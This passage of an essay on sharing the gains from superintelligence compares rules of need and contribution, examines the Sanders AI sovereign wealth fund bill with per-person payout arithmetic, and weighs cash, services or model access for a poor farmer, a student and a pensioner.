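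The argument is much stronger for the pensioner than for the farmer. Nobody can currently stop him from ageing, so superintelligence may be his only chance of a much longer life, whereas richer people could already give the farmer much of what she lacks. The bigger problem is that if the treatment never reaches her village, she loses 12 years instead of gaining two (last row of the table), and $3,000 is poor compensation for that. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but he does not examine the question in his paper.

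Recent investment gives little reason to assume the benefits will reach poor countries on their own. AI attracted 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, but less than 1% of AI investment goes towards social impact, according to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). Khan's *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (2026) reports that government ministers at an investment congress called for joint action to avoid a "colonisation" of advanced technology. Poor countries can benefit from investment made elsewhere, since a drug developed in Boston can save lives in Nigeria, but somebody has to pay to get it there.

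#### Who counts as worst off?

The rule of need is harder to apply once length of life counts as well as money. Bostrom describes four ways to judge who is unfortunate, and they give different answers for our three people:

| A person is badly off if they have | Worst off |
|---|---|
| Few years left | The pensioner, with 12 |
| Had few years so far | The student, with 20 |
| A short life in total | The farmer, with 70, against 87 and 88 |
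| Not yet reached about 70 | The student and the farmer |

Bostrom rejects the second view with a medical example. Two patients, aged 10 and 20, have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a therapy that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems wrong that the younger patient should have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far, when both would otherwise die at 30.

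Bostrom calls the fourth view the "full cup" because it treats life after about 70 as adding little, like water poured into a cup that is already full. It favours a later launch, since young people could lose their chance of a normal lifespan, while the old have already had theirs. He suspects the view seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might cure. Even today, old people often value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

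The third view seems the most reasonable, because it counts a long life as a benefit whatever age someone has reached. It also gives priority to the farmer, the poorest of the three. When a fund's managers can't tell whether old age or poverty should count for more, they can at least start with people who are both poor and likely to die young.

### A national fund for a worldwide risk

The Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, provides for payments "to the American people" and a decent standard of living for every "man, woman and child in the United States". That covers only about 4% of the people exposed to the risk. The bill would not pay the farmer, or the student and the pensioner if they live in Norway.

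Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay each American more than $1,000 a year. The figure assumes that the fund is worth $7 trillion and pays out 5% of its value annually. If it earned a 5% return and paid all of it to the world's 8 billion people instead, the sum would be:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 8 billion = about $44 a year each

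At a return of 3%, everyone would get $26, and at 8%, $70. These are upper limits, because the bill deducts administrative costs. It also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. Fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none, so the fund might not have $350 billion in cash to hand out.

Sharing with everyone would cost each American about $986 a year, roughly 2.5% of what the average American spends. The farmer's $44 would raise her spending by 4.4%. If the $350 billion went only to the poorest tenth of humanity, they would get about $440 each, which would raise the spending of someone on $1,000 a year by 44%. So a sum that looks trivial when divided equally could still change many lives if it went to the people who need it most.

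If each country shares only the gains of its own developers, people in countries without a leading developer bear the risk and get no share of the gains. American politicians have a reason to favour Americans, who elect them. They can also argue that Congress can tax only the companies within its reach and that other countries are free to do the same, but Nigeria can't take half the stock of a company in San Francisco.

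A rich country could give away some of its gains without sharing them equally. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. The United States is nowhere near that rich. Its output is around $30 trillion, and 0.1% of that comes to about $4 for each person living elsewhere.

Some campaigners want a wider fund. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* suggests paying dividends at the state, national "or even global level", and points out that Alaska and the Marshall Islands already pay people from public funds. Both have tiny populations compared with the world's, though, and many of the poorest people have no bank account or official identity, so a global fund would have to spend some of its money finding them.

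Roll Call expected the Sanders bill to fail while Republicans controlled Congress, so even the national dividend is a long way off. The bill's limits are only partly due to politics, and they also conflict with its own argument.

### Does humanity's knowledge belong to Americans?

The bill's findings call AI a "public resource" that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and ideas from many generations. They conclude that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". But the bill pays only Americans. If AI's value comes from what humanity knows, the other 96% of people have the same kind of claim, and Sanders gives no reason to ignore it.

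In his DT Next article, he compares this knowledge to oil, which pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska. The comparison supports sharing the gains, but not with only one country. Norway's oil lies in Norwegian territory, so it makes sense for Norwegians to own it. A proof by an Indian mathematician or a recipe from Azerbaijan isn't an American resource just because a company in California copied it.

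Knowledge also differs from oil because using it doesn't use it up. After a developer trains a model on a novel, the novelist still has her book, whereas Norway would lose a stolen barrel of oil. She can still complain that nobody asked her, or that the model now competes with her. Sanders writes that the companies have "essentially" stolen people's work. A translator who lost her job to a system trained on her translations has a much stronger case than someone whose old restaurant review made no noticeable difference.

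It is hard to say how many people contributed. Sanders refers in his article to the creative work of millions of people, while his office's press release says tens of millions and the bill says hundreds of millions. These may all be loose descriptions, but a fund that paid contributors would need an accurate count. Split equally, $350 billion a year would give 10 million people $35,000 each, or 500 million people $700 each.

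Paying people for their text would also favor the languages and places where people already publish the most. Khaleej Times reports a Gates Foundation finding that more than 90% of the data used to train early large language models came from English-language sources. Wealthy English speakers would collect much of the money, and the farmer would get nothing. Much of the text comes from writers who have died, and somebody would have to decide who inherits their share.

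Sanders's talk of collective knowledge suggests dividing the gains equally. If the contribution belongs to humanity as a whole, everyone has the same claim to what it produces. The farmer would get $3,000 instead of nothing, for much the same reason that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh include people who contributed only indirectly. But equal shares don't reward individual contributions, so the translator could reasonably ask for a separate payment.

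Wiaterek (2025) argues in *The Vatican's Lessons for AI Benefit-Sharing* that companies that profit from global data should compensate the communities they took it from. She also draws on the Catholic "preferential option for the poor", which puts the most marginalised people first. These principles support each other when a company has taken data from a poor community, but they conflict when it has ignored the community, as developers have ignored the farmer. It would be perverse to tell the farmer she gets no share because nobody thought her language was worth collecting. Developers should pay contributors what they owe them, but that debt is a poor basis for dividing the remaining gains.

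### Children and people not yet born

A child has at least as strong a claim as an adult under every rule except contribution. The girl in Azerbaijan faces the same danger as her mother and has more years to lose. Leaving children out would also shift money away from poor countries. About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with roughly 30% of people worldwide and 20% of Americans. A worldwide fund that paid only adults would cut Nigeria's share by more than a quarter and raise America's.

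A child's money is usually held in trust until she grows up. That works badly here, because a catastrophe could kill her first. It would be better to let her parents spend at least some of it on her now, even though a few would waste it.

People not yet born are a harder case. Bostrom and colleagues say that a share should go to everyone alive during the dangerous transition and to anyone else "who could be negatively affected by it". Someone born next year will be exposed if the transition comes later, so she should have the same claim as people alive today. But someone born long after a successful launch never faced its danger. If the launch had killed everyone, she would never have existed, and it is unclear who would have a claim to compensation. She could still have a claim based on need, or on her share of humanity's knowledge.

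How fast a fund spends affects how much each of these groups receives. Selling the $7 trillion fund at its current value would give everyone alive $875 now, while keeping the shares at a 5% return would give them $44 a year. The yearly payments would take 20 years to add up to $875. The pensioner, with 12 years left, would collect only $525. Anyone who expects a catastrophe within 20 years should also prefer the lump sum. The Sanders bill favours later generations by protecting the shares, which makes sense for wealth that everyone will inherit but is less suitable as compensation for a danger people face now.

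### Money, services or access to models

A developer could give people cash, services such as health care, or access to its models. Cash is the best starting point for the farmer, because she can spend it on whatever she lacks most. But cash payments can be unreliable. The Alaska dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate bill's findings. A family that depended on the larger payment would have had to cut its spending sharply.

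Giving people access to a model may be an efficient way to share the gains, since access can be worth much more to the user than it costs the developer. But equal access can produce very unequal benefits. According to Gates Foundation figures reported by Khaleej Times, leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% of the time in Yoruba. The student can dictate an essay in English, while the farmer may struggle to use the system in Yoruba. Wiaterek suggests funding AI projects in indigenous languages and giving developing countries cheaper access to computing power. These measures would make access more valuable to the farmer, though she might still prefer cash.

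Services make the most sense when people couldn't buy them with their share of the money. Suppose a developer's AI discovers a treatment that sells for $10,000 but costs $50 to make. The farmer couldn't afford the treatment if the developer gave her $50, but the developer could spend that $50 making her a dose, which would be worth far more to her. Bostrom and colleagues imagine people receiving futuristic health care in addition to a $40,000 income. A developer who defends the risk by promising longer lives should therefore provide the medicine, including to people too poor to be customers, and distribute the rest of the gains as cash.
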